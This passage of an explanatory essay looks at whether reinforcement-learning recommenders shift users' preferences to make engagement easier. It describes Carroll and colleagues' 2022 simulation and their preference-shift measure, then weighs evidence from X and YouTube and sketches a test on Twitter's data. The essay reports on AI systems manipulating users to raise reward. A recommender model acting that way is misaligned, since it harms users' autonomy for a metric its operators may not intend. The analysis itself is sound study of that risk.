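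A company's A/B tests are also an outer loop. If one version of a ranking raised engagement by changing what users wanted, the team would see only the higher engagement and might launch that version. But these tests are short, so they would mostly select versions that raise engagement quickly.

Some recommenders, however, are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. YouTube and Meta have published work on such recommenders. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that these systems have a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

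In their simulation, a recommender trained this way drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can change people without planning to. To measure the change, Carroll and colleagues compared each user's preferences with those the same user would have developed when shown random items:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

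Here $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ is the user's actual preferences, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations. Each product is the item's value under the corresponding preferences. $D$ is large if the user now enjoys items that would have had little appeal without the recommender's influence. On the researchers' overall measure, the system trained by reinforcement learning did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system they penalized for shifting preferences. The penalized system still generated engagement.

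### What researchers have observed outside simulations

These simulations show that Russell's mechanism can work if recommendations change people's preferences and something selects for the changes that raise engagement. Neither study measured this on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Later evidence from real platforms supports only part of the claim. The experiment on X shows that a ranked feed can change people's political opinions and whom they follow. But it didn't measure whether their clicks became easier to predict, and it found no effect on affective polarization or party identification. On YouTube, recommendations for heavy viewers of far-right videos were milder than what they were already watching.

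Ranking can also change opinions without benefiting the system. If X shows more conservative posts because they attract replies, some readers will become more conservative as a side effect, whether or not conservatives engage more. Russell's claim is stronger, because it requires the system to favor posts because they change people in ways that later raise engagement.

Twitter's long-running control group would have allowed a good test of the first part. After several years, the company could have shown the same random posts to users with ranked and chronological feeds, trained a separate model on an equal number of reactions from each group, and compared how accurately the models predicted reactions to new posts. If ranking makes people more predictable, the ranked group's model should be more accurate. To learn whether the system had been selecting for predictability, the company would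 need to compare a ranking trained only on immediate reactions with one trained on engagement over several months. If the second made people more predictable than the first, that would be the best evidence yet that Russell is right about a deployed system.
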